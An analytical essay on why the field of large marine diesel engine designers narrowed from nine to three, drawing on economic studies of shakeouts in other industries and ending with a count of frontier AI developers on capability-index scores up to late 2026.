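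Long strokes suited uniflow engines, in which fresh air pushes the burnt gas straight out at the top. In a loop-scavenged engine the air has to travel up the cylinder and back down, so a longer cylinder is harder to clear of burnt gas. Sulzer and MAN both found that in these engines they could not usefully make the stroke much more than twice the cylinder's width.

In 1978 B&W surprised the industry again with an engine that used 7% less fuel. Its earlier engines had sent each cylinder's burst of exhaust straight to the turbocharger. The new one first collected the exhaust in a large chamber, so it reached the turbine at a steady pressure. Götaverken, Fiat and others had used such systems for years, but B&W had long argued that its own method was better and may have come to believe it. Better turbochargers now made the steady-pressure system practical for B&W too.

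Its rivals responded quickly. Between October 1977 and September 1980, B&W, MAN and Sulzer announced twelve versions of an engine with 900-millimetre cylinders. MAN announced engines with two turbocharging stages, but neither they nor its electronically controlled fuel system went to sea. Mitsubishi sold two-stage engines but dropped them after four years because ordinary turbochargers had become good enough.

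In December 1981 Sulzer gave up loop scavenging and announced a range of uniflow engines with exhaust valves, although it had recently run advertisements questioning the need for such valves. Two months later the combined MAN B&W responded with an even longer stroke, more than three times the cylinder's width.

New models now came out every two or three years, compared with every six or seven in the 1950s. Designers no longer had time to learn how one engine performed at sea before they finished the next. Most of the cylinder liners in MAN B&W's big engine for container ships cracked around their cooling pipes. The company had to change the design and find a replacement for the liners in ships already in service. A firm with 3% of the market would have struggled to survive such a mistake.

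### B&W, Doxford and Fiat

B&W failed financially just as its engines were becoming the best on the market. In 1979 its majority owner was close to bankruptcy and decided to sell the engine divisions to MAN. MAN bought them in 1980 and decided the same year to end its own two-stroke development, according to *Man B W brings two-stroke slow-speed engines back to Europe*. MAN gave B&W's designers in Copenhagen responsibility for two-stroke engines and kept four-stroke engines in Augsburg.

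The year before, MAN's technical director, A. Schiff, had told the press that an engine without valves was better than a uniflow engine with the same fuel consumption. Once MAN owned both designs, it chose the uniflow one. This was probably sensible, since Sulzer made the same choice a year later without acquiring another firm. The combined company later used MAN's methods of cooling cylinder covers and adjusting fuel injection. Licensees of both firms moved to the new company, which gave it a larger network than either had alone.

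Doxford had lost ground much earlier. After the war it had 13 licensees in Britain and nine abroad. In the early 1950s crankshafts broke in some of its engines, and Doxford lost customers as many licensees turned to other designs. Riviera, whose account draws on an association of Doxford enthusiasts, says that some European repair yards saw as many broken crankshafts from other makes. The old crankshaft was also too flexible for more than six cylinders, which limited the engine's power until the J-type of the 1960s.

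Doxford defended its slow progress by saying that its works had been fully occupied with orders until 1958. Those orders were mostly for cargo ships and tankers of up to 18,000 tons. It spent much of the 1970s developing the Seahorse, a medium-speed engine, with its licensee Hawthorn Leslie, but never sold one. It sold ten engines of its last model, which was designed for small ships. Dragsted finds that one of Doxford's late long-stroke engines burned about 4% more fuel than a B&W engine of similar size, although the Doxford engine had a longer stroke. He thinks the company should have modernised its long-stroke engines instead of developing the Seahorse.

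Fiat's engine works joined the state-owned company Ansaldo in the early 1970s to form Grandi Motori Trieste (GMT), which had a large new factory. GMT was still producing original ideas when it took the Sulzer licence. MAN B&W later copied GMT's method of cooling cylinder liners to cure the cracks in the container-ship engine.

### Were the gains shrinking?

Engineers state fuel consumption as the grams of oil an engine burns to deliver one horsepower for one hour. To turn this into efficiency, compare the work done with the heat in the fuel. One horsepower-hour equals about 632 kilocalories, and the published figures from the 1970s onwards assume 10.2 kilocalories in each gram of oil. For an engine that burns *g* grams,

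efficiency = 632 / (10.2 × *g*) ≈ 62 / *g*.

The table applies this to figures that Dragsted gives for large engines, and assumes the same fuel for the earliest ones.

| Year | Engine | Grams per horsepower-hour | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1952 | B&W, without turbocharger | 162 | 38% |
| 1952 | B&W, turbocharged | 158 | 39% |
| 1967 | B&W K98FF | 157 | 39% |
| 1977 | Sulzer RLA90 | 149 | 42% |
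| 1978 | B&W L90GFC | 140.5 | 44% |
| 1980 | Sulzer RLB90 | 137 | 45% |
| 1981 | Sulzer RTA84 | 124 | 50% |
| 1988 | Sulzer RTA84C | 126 | 49% |
| 1993 | Mitsubishi UEC85LSC | 121 | 51% |
| 1998 | MAN B&W K98MC | 126 | 49% |

Diesel's 1897 engine was about 26% efficient. Efficiency rose by half before 1952, hardly changed for fifteen years, jumped between 1977 and 1981, and then levelled off.

Some of the jump comes from a change in how makers reported fuel consumption. Before 1980 a published figure could be wrong by 3% in either direction. Later, makers allowed a margin only for consumption above the published figure, and engines on the test bed typically used 3 to 5 grams more than that figure. But adding 5 grams to the 1981 figure still leaves a fall of 20 grams in four years, compared with 13 grams over the previous quarter-century.

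The levelling-off also has more than one cause. The engines from 1988 onwards in the table are for container ships, which need engines with high power and relatively short strokes. In the late 1990s, international limits on nitrogen oxide emissions made designers delay combustion, which lowers the temperature in the cylinder but wastes some fuel. Power kept rising in the meantime, and by 2000 the largest engines produced about 8,000 horsepower per cylinder, twice as much as around 1970.

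Most of the exits came while engines were still improving quickly, which fits poorly with the idea that firms left because the easy gains had run out. Stork-Werkspoor and Götaverken left while fuel economy was improving slowly, but firms were then competing on power, which was rising fast. Doxford and MAN's own design disappeared during the period's fastest improvement in fuel economy. Only one more designer, Fiat's GMT, dropped out after the gains became small.

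The idea holds up better if it is limited to loop-scavenged and cross-scavenged engines, whose gains ran out while uniflow engines could still improve a great deal. MAN, Sulzer and Fiat then had to replace their designs. Sulzer redesigned its engines from scratch, MAN bought a better design and Fiat licensed one. By 2000 the three surviving makes were so alike that Dragsted found it almost impossible to tell them apart.

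### The merger that would have left two

The three firms nearly became two in 1989, when MAN B&W and Sulzer agreed that MAN would take over Sulzer's diesel business, which had roughly 850 employees. MarineLink's *MAN B&W Diesel To Takeover Sulzer's Diesel Activities* gives their shares of the slow-engine power installed in ships completed in 1988 as 50.6% for MAN B&W and about 39% for Sulzer. MAN B&W claimed almost 53%, based on different statistics.

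If a single firm, presumably Mitsubishi, held the remaining 10.4%, the concentration index (HHI) was

50.6² + 39² + 10.4² ≈ 4,190.

That is more than twice the level at which American agencies now call a market highly concentrated. After the merger the index would have been

89.6² + 10.4² ≈ 8,140.

In Germany then, as now, the Federal Cartel Office judged mergers by their effect on competition. If it forbade a merger, the companies could ask the economics minister to allow it in the wider public interest. Budzinski and Stöhr (2018), in *Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung*, studied all 22 such applications since 1973. In their application, MAN and Sulzer argued that merging would make them more competitive abroad, preserve jobs and skills, and cut costs. The Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, recommended refusal, and the minister agreed. According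 to Dragsted, the ministry announced its veto in January 1990 on the grounds that the merger would create a monopoly.

The minister could have approved MAN and Sulzer's merger, as ministers had approved other mergers against the commission's advice in the 1970s. Of six applications from mechanical engineering, three succeeded at least in part, the companies withdrew two, and a minister turned down only MAN and Sulzer's.

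The attempt still reduced Sulzer's market share, because shipowners had reason to avoid engines from a company that might soon belong to its main competitor. Sulzer's parent company had little interest in heavy industry and still wanted to sell. In July 1990 the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri and two German shipbuilding groups took a majority stake, and the business became New Sulzer Diesel. The Finnish engine maker Wärtsilä bought it in 1997. The competition decision therefore kept a third designer in the market, even though its parent had wanted to sell to the market leader.

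### More places to build, fewer to design

In 1952 shipbuilders across Europe and Japan were already making engines from the designers' drawings. Engine building followed shipbuilding to Asia, and South Korea, China and Japan now build most of the world's large marine diesels. The three designers earn licence fees on these engines. The market for building them is therefore much less concentrated than the market for designing them.

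Some licensees know how to test, repair and sometimes improve the best engines, as well as build them from drawings. Mitsui, a Japanese licensee of B&W, had the first of B&W's long-stroke engines ready for testing in 1976. When the liners cracked in MAN B&W's container-ship engine, Mitsui supplied replacement liners made of two metals, which owners could fit without major changes. Diesel United, another Japanese builder, tested the first twelve-cylinder version of Sulzer's largest engine type in 1997.

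But no licensee since Götaverken appears to have used that knowledge to develop a lasting range of large engines of its own. Licensees have little reason to try, because a licence gives them a design that already has a record at sea, without the cost of developing one. Licensing therefore spread engine building across firms but also made it easier for firms to stop designing engines, as Götaverken and Fiat did.

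Builders have become designers by taking over existing design businesses. In 2015 Wärtsilä moved its slow-engine business into a joint venture with China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which soon became the sole owner. The company, now called WinGD, is still based in Winterthur, where Sulzer designed its engines. In 2017 Mitsubishi combined its slow-engine business with Kobe Diesel, which had long built Mitsubishi's engines under licence, to form Japan Engine Corporation (J-ENG). The third designer is the former MAN B&W business, called Everllence since 2025.

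The three designers have also built engines for new fuels, which might have been an opening for newcomers. Shipping companies want to reduce their carbon emissions and are considering methanol and ammonia, among other fuels. Ships with methanol engines from the Copenhagen designers have been at sea since 2016, and WinGD now sells methanol engines too. Ammonia contains no carbon, but it is poisonous and hard to ignite. All three designers have built engines that run on it.

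No outside designer has used these fuels to establish a rival range of large engines, probably because a methanol or ammonia engine keeps most of the existing machine. The fuel system and safety equipment change, but the crankshaft, bearings, pistons and turbochargers stay much the same. Gort and Konakayama expected rapid technical change to make established producers' experience less valuable. Here most of that experience still applies, and a newcomer has to master the rest of the engine as well as the new fuel.

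### Locomotives and small engines

The American diesel locomotive industry is a second case. Around 1950 five companies sold heavy diesel locomotives: General Motors, Alco, Baldwin, Lima-Hamilton and Fairbanks-Morse. Baldwin and Lima-Hamilton merged, and the merged company stopped production in 1956. Fairbanks-Morse left the market soon afterwards, and Alco closed its American locomotive business in 1969. Today two companies dominate the market for new freight locomotives: Wabtec and Caterpillar, which owns the former General Motors business.

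Wabtec's locomotives, though, come from a later entrant, General Electric, which had supplied electrical equipment for Alco's locomotives before it launched its own main-line diesel around 1960. General Electric overtook General Motors in the 1980s, and its locomotive business became part of Wabtec in 2019. So a newcomer can reach the top of a narrowing field if it is a large company that already makes much of the product.

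Many firms still design small diesels for tractors, pumps, generators or boats, including Kubota, Yanmar, Isuzu, Cummins, Deutz, Hatz and Caterpillar's subsidiary Perkins. China has many makers of its own. These engines use the same basic process as ship engines and have had as long to mature. If a shortage of easy improvements were enough to reduce a field to three firms, it should have done so for small diesels too.

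A maker of small engines can run many prototypes on test benches until they break and spread the cost over many thousands of sales. A ship-engine designer sells far fewer engines, and a single prototype can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Small engines also serve many separate markets, so a firm can do well in one without matching every competitor in the others.

### What pushed the ship-engine designers out

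High development costs relative to sales best explain why Stork-Werkspoor and Götaverken left. Dragsted gives this as the main reason in both cases, and both firms left after the leaders had moved to much larger cylinders. Development costs also contributed to Doxford's decline, since work on the Seahorse took several years and was repeatedly interrupted for lack of money. The evidence is mostly Dragsted's judgement, supported by market shares and abandoned projects. He does not say what each firm spent, so it is uncertain how heavy the costs were.

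Cost explains B&W's sale less well. B&W was one of the two largest designers, and its latest engines were selling because they were good. The sale resulted from its owner's poor finances and from earlier decisions to spend engine profits on a shipyard. A well-funded B&W could probably have stayed independent. MAN would then have faced the same choice as Sulzer, and there might have been four designers in the 1980s instead of three.

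Weak home shipyards mattered most for Doxford. British yards had historically built 75% to 80% of their output for British owners (Murphy, 2020, *Research Organizations in British Shipbuilding and Large Marine Engine Manufacture*). When those yards declined, Doxford had few other customers left, because so many licensees had already moved to rival designs. The government nationalised most of the industry in 1977, and the state corporation that then owned Doxford decided to stop making its engines.

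A strong home industry helped Mitsubishi in the same way. For a time it concentrated on small, slow, direct-drive engines that Japanese yards wanted and no other firm offered. But Götaverken left the market when Swedish shipbuilding was still among the largest in the world. And Sulzer, which led the market from 1964 until B&W's recovery, came from a landlocked country. Its licensees gave it the access to shipyards that other designers had at home.

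The oil shocks came too late to explain the first three departures in the table. They hastened the later ones by reducing orders for ships and making fuel consumption the main thing buyers compared. That favoured firms that had a uniflow engine and the money to redesign it every two or three years. Without the rise in oil prices, MAN, Sulzer and Fiat could probably have kept selling engines without exhaust valves for much longer, because these were simpler and cheaper to build.

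## How often other industries opened and then narrowed

The number of firms designing large marine diesels fell from nine to three, while many firms still design small ones. Economists have counted producers in enough other industries to tell which outcome is more common, at least for goods made in the United States.

### Forty-six new products

Gort and Klepper (1982), in *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations*, followed 46 products from their first commercial sale until as late as 1973. They divided each product's history into five stages according to net entry, the change in the number of producers:

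1. A few firms, usually two or three, sell the product.
2. Many others rush in.
3. Arrivals and departures roughly balance, so the number of firms stays near its peak.
4. More firms leave than arrive. This is the shakeout.
5. The number settles at a lower level.

A firm that stopped making a product counted as an exit even if it went on making other things. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, note that Gort and Klepper reported the time to a shakeout for 39 products, some of which, including nylon and ball-point pens, had not yet reached one.

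Agarwal later collected new data up to 1991 on 31 products from the same pool and added contact lenses and video recorders. Of these 33 products, 26 had passed a clear peak in the number of firms. Half had peaked within 30 years of the first sale.

| Years since first sale | Products whose number of firms had peaked | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% |
| 30 | 17 | 52% |
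| 40 | 21 | 64% |
| 50 | 23 | 70% |
| Any age, by 1991 | 26 | 79% |

The shares in the later rows are slightly too low because some products were still young in 1991. Video recorders, for instance, had been on sale for only 18 years. But age does not explain every exception. Combination locks had been on sale for about 80 years and were still gaining producers.

Some declines were much larger than others. Agarwal fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms making each product. By 1991 the curve for household freezers had fallen by about three-quarters from its peak, and the curve for photocopiers by more than half. The curves for antibiotics and jet engines had fallen by only about a quarter, so a shakeout does not always leave only a handful of firms.

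These samples probably overstate how often the number of companies making a new product falls. Both cover only American manufacturers, so a factory that closes because of imports reduces the count even if the number of producers worldwide is growing. They also count every maker of a product, including those that could not make the best version. They may understate the decline in one respect, because Agarwal left out products, such as DDT, that firms had stopped making altogether.

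### Why some shakeouts come sooner

Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts came earlier for products whose prices fell faster. The price of penicillin fell by an average of 57% a year, and its shakeout began after seven years. The price of zips fell by 4% a year, and their shakeout began after 63 years.

They argue that firms tend to leave when their equipment needs replacing. A firm may keep using a machine even when business is poor, because what it paid for the machine is a sunk cost. Once the machine is out of date, the firm has to decide whether to buy another. The first wave of producers bought their machines at about the same time, so many of them face this decision together. Faster technical progress makes the machines obsolete sooner.

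In their model, *g* is the yearly rate of technical progress, *r* the interest rate and *c* the yearly cost of running a machine, as a fraction of its purchase price. The number of years before replacement, *T*, is the solution to

((*r* + *c*)/*c*)(*r* + *g*) = *g* exp(−*rT*) + *r* exp(*gT*).

Jovanovic and Tse set *r* at 7% and found that a *c* of 3.9% fitted the data best. With these values, the first wave of replacement comes after about 31 years if progress is 5% a year, 11 years if it is 20%, and 6 years if it is 50%.

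Airline records support the link between old equipment and exit. American airlines that left the business had aircraft averaging 17 years old, compared with about 10 for the survivors. The evidence on timing is weaker, because the fitted curve explains about half the variation among only eight products and the dates are open to dispute. Television's shakeout began 33 years after its first sale if sales began in 1929. Jovanovic and Tse also tried a later starting point, based on sales from 1947, and measured to the middle of the shakeout, which gave only eight years. The model is also better at explaining when firms leave than why fewer firms replace them.

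### Four sharp shakeouts

*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) examines the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries in detail. The table's counts for cars and televisions come from Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, those for tyres from Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, and those for penicillin from *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014).

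| Industry | Peak number of producers | Year of peak | Later number | Fall | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | About 1909 | 9 by the early 1940s | 97% | Just over 30 years |
| Tyres | 278 | 1922 | 49 in 1950 | 82% | 28 years |
| Televisions | 105 | 1949 | 21 by the end of the 1980s | 80% | At most 40 years |
| Penicillin | 30 | 1952 | About 9 in the early 1980s | 70% | About 30 years |

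Falling demand did not start these shakeouts. Tyre output grew strongly until 1929, by which time more than half the producers had gone. Penicillin output rose until the mid-1970s. Acquisitions made up only 3% of exits from penicillin after the peak, so mergers mattered less there than in large marine diesels.

The tyre industry also shows that a rush of new firms can be a misleading sign that an industry is opening up. Between 1917 and 1922, 249 firms entered and the number of producers rose from 157 to 278, but a shakeout then began. More than 56% of the new firms lasted less than five years. Many had entered while the cord tyre, a longer-lasting design, was taking over the market.

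Tyre makers that started before 1917 survived for 13 years on average, compared with seven for those that started between 1917 and 1922. Part of this gap arose because the older firms had more years in business before the yearly exit rate jumped from about 8% to 20%. But the newer firms also exited at a higher rate than the older ones.

Early entrants were also far more likely to become leaders. Klepper counts 11 future leaders among the 105 tyre firms that entered from 1901 to 1911, and five among the 406 that entered from 1912 to 1925. In television, seven of the 72 entrants from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with one of the next 84. The leaders made nearly all the major innovations in both industries. Klepper credits them with more than 22 of the 24 in television, splitting the credit for some.

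Klepper thinks that size and innovation reinforce each other. An invention that cuts the cost of a tyre by a dollar saves a million dollars a year for a firm that makes a million tyres a year, but only ten thousand for a firm that makes ten thousand. The larger firm can therefore spend more on research, which lowers its costs and helps it grow further. Early entrants have had the most time to grow, so newcomers eventually cannot catch up.

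But the early entrants may have been better firms to begin with. Many of the leading television makers had made radios, and larger and more experienced radio makers were more likely to enter television and to last in it. Early leaders also did not always stay ahead. In cars, Ford and most of the other later leaders overtook an earlier group that included Locomobile. In semiconductors, firms such as Intel and Micron later displaced early leaders such as General Electric and RCA. Many of the newcomers were spin-offs, founded by people leaving established firms. Early entry gives a firm an advantage, but experienced people can take much of it with them to a new company.

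Some economists have attributed shakeouts in the tyre industry to the Banbury mixer, a machine that may have favoured large plants. Others think shakeouts in general result from the arrival of a dominant design. Klepper and Simons found no single invention or design that set off the four shakeouts they studied.

Klepper calls these four industries "extreme cases", so they are good evidence of how a severe shakeout proceeds but not of how common one is. The car figures also stop before foreign companies sold and built large numbers of cars in America. Worldwide, there are far more than nine carmakers, and electric cars have recently brought in many new ones, especially in China.

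### Why the early years are often open

At first, much of what a firm needs to know about a new product comes from outside the firms already making it. Gort and Klepper thought this drew in newcomers until existing producers' experience came to matter more.

Producers also sometimes help their rivals. In *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, Bessen and Nuvolari studied three nineteenth-century cases in which firms shared technical knowledge and still made high profits for a decade or more.

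| Case | Main period of sharing | Profits | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms in the United States | 1817–1833 | Mills paid yearly dividends of 8% to 27.5% of capital until 1826, then 5% to 13.8% | Labour per yard of cloth fell by 79% compared with handlooms |
| Bessemer steel in the United States | 1867–1877 | A leading works earned 20% to 30% of its capital a year in 1876–78 | The price of steel rail, less the cost of pig iron, fell by 78% |
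| Steam pumping engines in Cornwall | 1811 to about 1870 | 25% to 44% of sales | Engines pumped more water with less coal |

Bessen and Nuvolari explain this by the fact that the older technology is still in use. Suppose cloth costs $10 to make the old way and $6 the new way, including a normal return on capital. As long as the new mills cannot supply the whole market, buyers still need the old producers, and the price stays near $10. The owner of a new mill earns an extra $4 whether or not a neighbour also uses the new method. If the owner finds a way to cut the cost to $5 and tells the neighbour, the price does not change, so the owner loses nothing and may learn something useful in return.

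Sharing becomes expensive once the new mills can supply everyone. Competition then pushes the price down towards $6, and a mill that keeps the $5 method to itself can earn a dollar more than its rivals.

The two American cases fit this account. By 1833 power looms had replaced handlooms for coarse cloth, and inventors patented the important loom improvements of the 1840s and 1850s. The early Bessemer steelmakers trained one another's staff, and their chief engineers met often. John Fritz, one of the engineers, recalled that "what each of us knew was common to all". In 1877, when Bessemer steel first made up more than half of the American rail market, the steelmakers restricted their patents to existing mills. The industry later consolidated, and U.S. Steel was formed in 1901. Cornish mines never displaced mines elsewhere, which may be why their engineers kept sharing for much longer.

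Sharing designs did not open the industry to everyone, because few people knew how to build and run the new machines. Alexander Holley, who designed most of the early American Bessemer works, was one of only three or four people in the country who could do so. This shortage kept the old technology in use, which protected the profits of the firms that shared their designs. The steelmakers also shared only with companies that had paid for a licence. The early diesel licences, granted while steam still powered most ships and factories, worked similarly.

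Three cases of sharing cannot show how often firms share. But they suggest that a technology's early openness is weak evidence that it will stay open, because the firms' reasons for sharing may disappear once the technology succeeds.

### Lasers and separate markets

The number of American laser producers grew for 35 years, reaching 172 in 1996. By 2007 only 87 were left, although sales had kept growing. Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018) point out that this shakeout came much later than in most other industries.

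Lasers made from different materials emit different wavelengths, which suit different jobs. Carbon dioxide lasers cut metal, helium-neon lasers read barcodes, and excimer lasers treat eyes. A better metal-cutting laser did little to threaten a firm that made lasers for eye surgery. Most firms made only one or two types, and no firm could spread its research costs over the whole industry.

Klepper and Thompson (2003), in *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure*, model an industry as a collection of such separate markets, which appear and disappear at random. If *C* firms could enter each new market, each does so with probability *θ*, *λ* new markets appear each year and each lasts *μ* years on average, the number of firms in business settles at about

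*C*(1 − exp(−*θλμ*)).

If 100 firms each have a 10% chance of entering any new market, one new market appears each year, and markets last ten years on average, about 63 firms are in business at any time. If new markets appear half as often, the number falls to about 39. An industry can therefore support many producers as long as new uses keep appearing and each needs its own product.

This model did not predict the shakeout. *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) extended it by letting one market absorb others. Around 1988, engineers developed a practical way to power solid-state lasers with small semiconductor lasers instead of lamps. Solid-state lasers became cheaper and more efficient, and their makers could also convert the light to many other wavelengths. They began to compete for jobs that other types of laser had done. Their share of all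 non-semiconductor lasers produced rose from 2% in 1994 to 40% in 2007.

The number of firms making solid-state lasers fell too, from 78 in 1997 to 50 in 2007. Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper's explanation is that larger producers now had a reason to spend heavily on a technology that served many markets. This fits the timing and the kinds of laser that lost producers, although they developed the explanation after the shakeout had begun. It suggests that separate uses protect small producers only until someone makes a general version good enough for most of those uses.

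### Industries that reopened

The number of producers sometimes rises again after a shakeout. Jovanovic and Tse list the dates that Gort and Klepper gave for their shakeouts, which can be checked against Agarwal's later data. Of the 22 products in both sets whose shakeout had an end date of 1973 or earlier, six either reached their highest number of producers after that date or were still gaining producers in 1991. The six were outboard motors, styrene, heat pumps, Freon compressors, jet engines and piezoelectric crystals.

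Outboard motors are the clearest example of a shakeout that didn't last. Gort and Klepper dated the industry's shakeout to 1921–23, but the number of producers peaked around 1966. Some of the other cases are less convincing, because the shakeouts lasted only two or three years and the two sets of counts were compiled separately. Even so, treating every recorded shakeout as permanent would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

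The steel industry reopened to new companies through a different production method. U.S. Steel began with about two-thirds of American output, and for decades a newcomer needed blast furnaces and a huge plant to compete. From the 1960s, companies such as Nucor built minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces and cost much less to set up. They started with simple products such as reinforcing bars for concrete and moved on to better grades. Electric furnaces now make most American steel.

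In the 1960s, IBM dominated mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments bought. Many new firms later entered the computer industry to make minicomputers and then personal computers, which were cheap enough for new buyers. IBM still dominates mainframes, so whether the industry reopened depends on whether a personal computer counts as the same technology as a mainframe.

Smaller hard disk drives repeatedly let newcomers and lesser producers displace the leading firms, according to research by Clayton Christensen that Klepper and Thompson cite. The industry still narrowed, and only three companies make hard disk drives today: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba.

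In steel, computers and disk drives, newcomers could start small, with customers whom the leaders served badly or not at all. The leaders' experience and equipment were also less useful for the new method or product, whereas in ship engines they were no less useful for new fuels. The laser industry stayed open because its markets were separate enough that the largest firm in one had little advantage in another.

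### What to expect of a new technology

On Agarwal's figures, a new manufactured product has about a 30% chance of reaching its peak number of producers within 20 years of its first sale, a 50% chance within 30 years, and at least a 70% chance within 50. If about a quarter of the declines after the peak reverse, as in the earlier sample, the chance of a lasting decline is somewhat above 50%.

A fall to a handful of producers is much less likely. Of the four industries that Klepper and Simons chose because their shakeouts were sharp, only cars and penicillin fell below ten producers, and the car count covered only one country. Tyres still had 49 producers and lasers had 87. The number of firms able to make the best version of each product could have been smaller or fallen sooner.

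Companies began selling access to large language models around 2020. If the number of these companies followed the pattern of the average product, it would have about a 30% chance of peaking by 2040 and an even chance by 2050. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the prices of most of these products, so Jovanovic and Tse's results suggest an earlier peak. But only one of their eight products, penicillin, had a comparable fall in price, so there is very little evidence for a shakeout within a decade.

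## How many developers work at the frontier of AI

Many organisations can train a language model, including universities and groups of volunteers. To test whether AI is narrowing to a few producers, we need to count those that can make the best model of the day, or one close to it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, its GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. With these scores we can define a frontier developer precisely. For a maximum lag of *L*, an organisation is at the frontier on date *t* if

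*s*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*t* − *L*),

where *s*(*t*) is the score of its best released model and *R*(*t* − *L*) is the record as it stood a time *L* earlier. On 31 August 2026, for example, the record from six months before was 156.22. Alibaba's best model scored 156.42, so Alibaba was within six months of the leader. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 156.15 and just missed.

The table applies this rule to Epoch's scores up to August 2026.

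| Date | Within six months of the leader | Number | Number within twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | OpenAI | 1 | No data |
| 30 June 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 3 | 3 |
| 31 December 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI | 6 | 9 |
| 30 June 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 3 | 9 |
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 3 | 8 |
| 30 June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 | 10 |
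| 31 August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba | 5 | 10 |
| 3 December 2026 (different index) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Amazon | At least 5 | No data |

The last row uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to calculate that the Chinese company Moonshot was 93 days behind the leader and Amazon was 177 days behind. OpenAI and Google almost certainly qualify too, because their models outscored Moonshot's on Artificial Analysis's main index in October.

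The number of developers within twelve months of the frontier rose from three to nine during 2024 and has stayed between eight and ten since. The number within six months has no clear trend. It reached six at the end of 2024, when several companies had just passed the record of the previous June. But OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and its best model was more than nine points ahead of DeepSeek's. Six months later, the number was back to three.

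The six-month counts are also sensitive to small differences in scores. Google fell half a point short of the cutoff in June 2026, while the uncertainty range around a typical score is about four points wide. In another version of the scores, which Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models, Google and Meta would both have met the June cutoff, and the count would have been four developers instead of two.

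From GPT-4's release until August 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set records on Epoch AI's index, and never more than two of them in the same year. GPT-4 led for about a year. The next-longest lead by a single model, OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI found. A company can lead for longer by beating its own record, as OpenAI did from April to November 2025. Globaia, a data-visualisation group, counts 12 changes of leader between March 2023 and late 2026.

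### Before GPT-4

Epoch's current scores start in 2023, so for earlier years we compare models by number of parameters, a cruder measure. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, when Google and Nvidia were already training larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, far more than any other language model of its kind. By the end of 2022, at least eight other companies or partnerships had trained a model that large: AI21 Labs, Microsoft with Nvidia, Inspur, DeepMind, Baidu, Google, Meta and BigScience, an international group of researchers.

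By this measure, the number of groups at the frontier grew from one to nine in little more than two years. But size is a poor guide to ability. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed another DeepMind model with 280 billion. GPT-4 then outperformed all nine groups' earlier models, and no other company matched its score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost a year later.

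### Entries, exits and mergers

Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral all dropped out of the twelve-month group on 12 September 2025. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models exactly a year earlier, and none of the three companies had yet matched those models' score.

Meta returned to the frontier in April 2026 with a new model, Muse Spark, so a company that falls behind in AI has not necessarily left for good. In contrast, none of the ship-engine designers that gave up their own designs ever came back. Mistral is still behind the frontier on Epoch's scores. Its Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, reached a level that OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier.

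The group has gained more members than it has lost. DeepSeek and xAI joined in 2024, Moonshot and Z.ai in 2025, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, in July 2026. MiniMax, another Chinese company, joined in early 2026 but had dropped out by August. Amazon's December 2024 model fell just short of the group, so Ergo, released two years later, is Amazon's first to get this close to the leader.

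Further from the frontier, turnover was much higher. Epoch's data include 16 lead developers of models released in 2023, but no 2026 models from nine of them, including Salesforce, Stability AI, Baichuan and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Most of the nine had never had a model close to the best, and Epoch may not have scored their later models. Still, this wider group looks more like the crowded early years of the tyre industry than the frontier group does.

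Mergers have removed few frontier developers so far. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, and Databricks bought MosaicML the same year. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been training large models. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026 but kept releasing models.

### Why other measures give other answers

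Akimitsu counts models released, using a broad definition of "frontier". On this count, the concentration index by developer was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares of the models. The index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to going from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8.

More than half of that rise depends on very few models. In 2025 China released 79 of the 164 models and the United States 68, which gives an index of about 4,100. The 2026 index of 5,539 covers only 23 models released up to July, with 16 from one country, six from another and one from a third. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 4,930. The two countries clearly dominate, but 23 models are too few to establish the size of the recent increase.

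Counting releases also gives the best model of the year the same weight as the hundredth-best. China released more models in 2025, but every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch.

Usage is a third measure. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software developers to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19% of the traffic in July 2026, and Chinese models together had about 66%. The figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and software developers who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most users about switching models and finding low prices.

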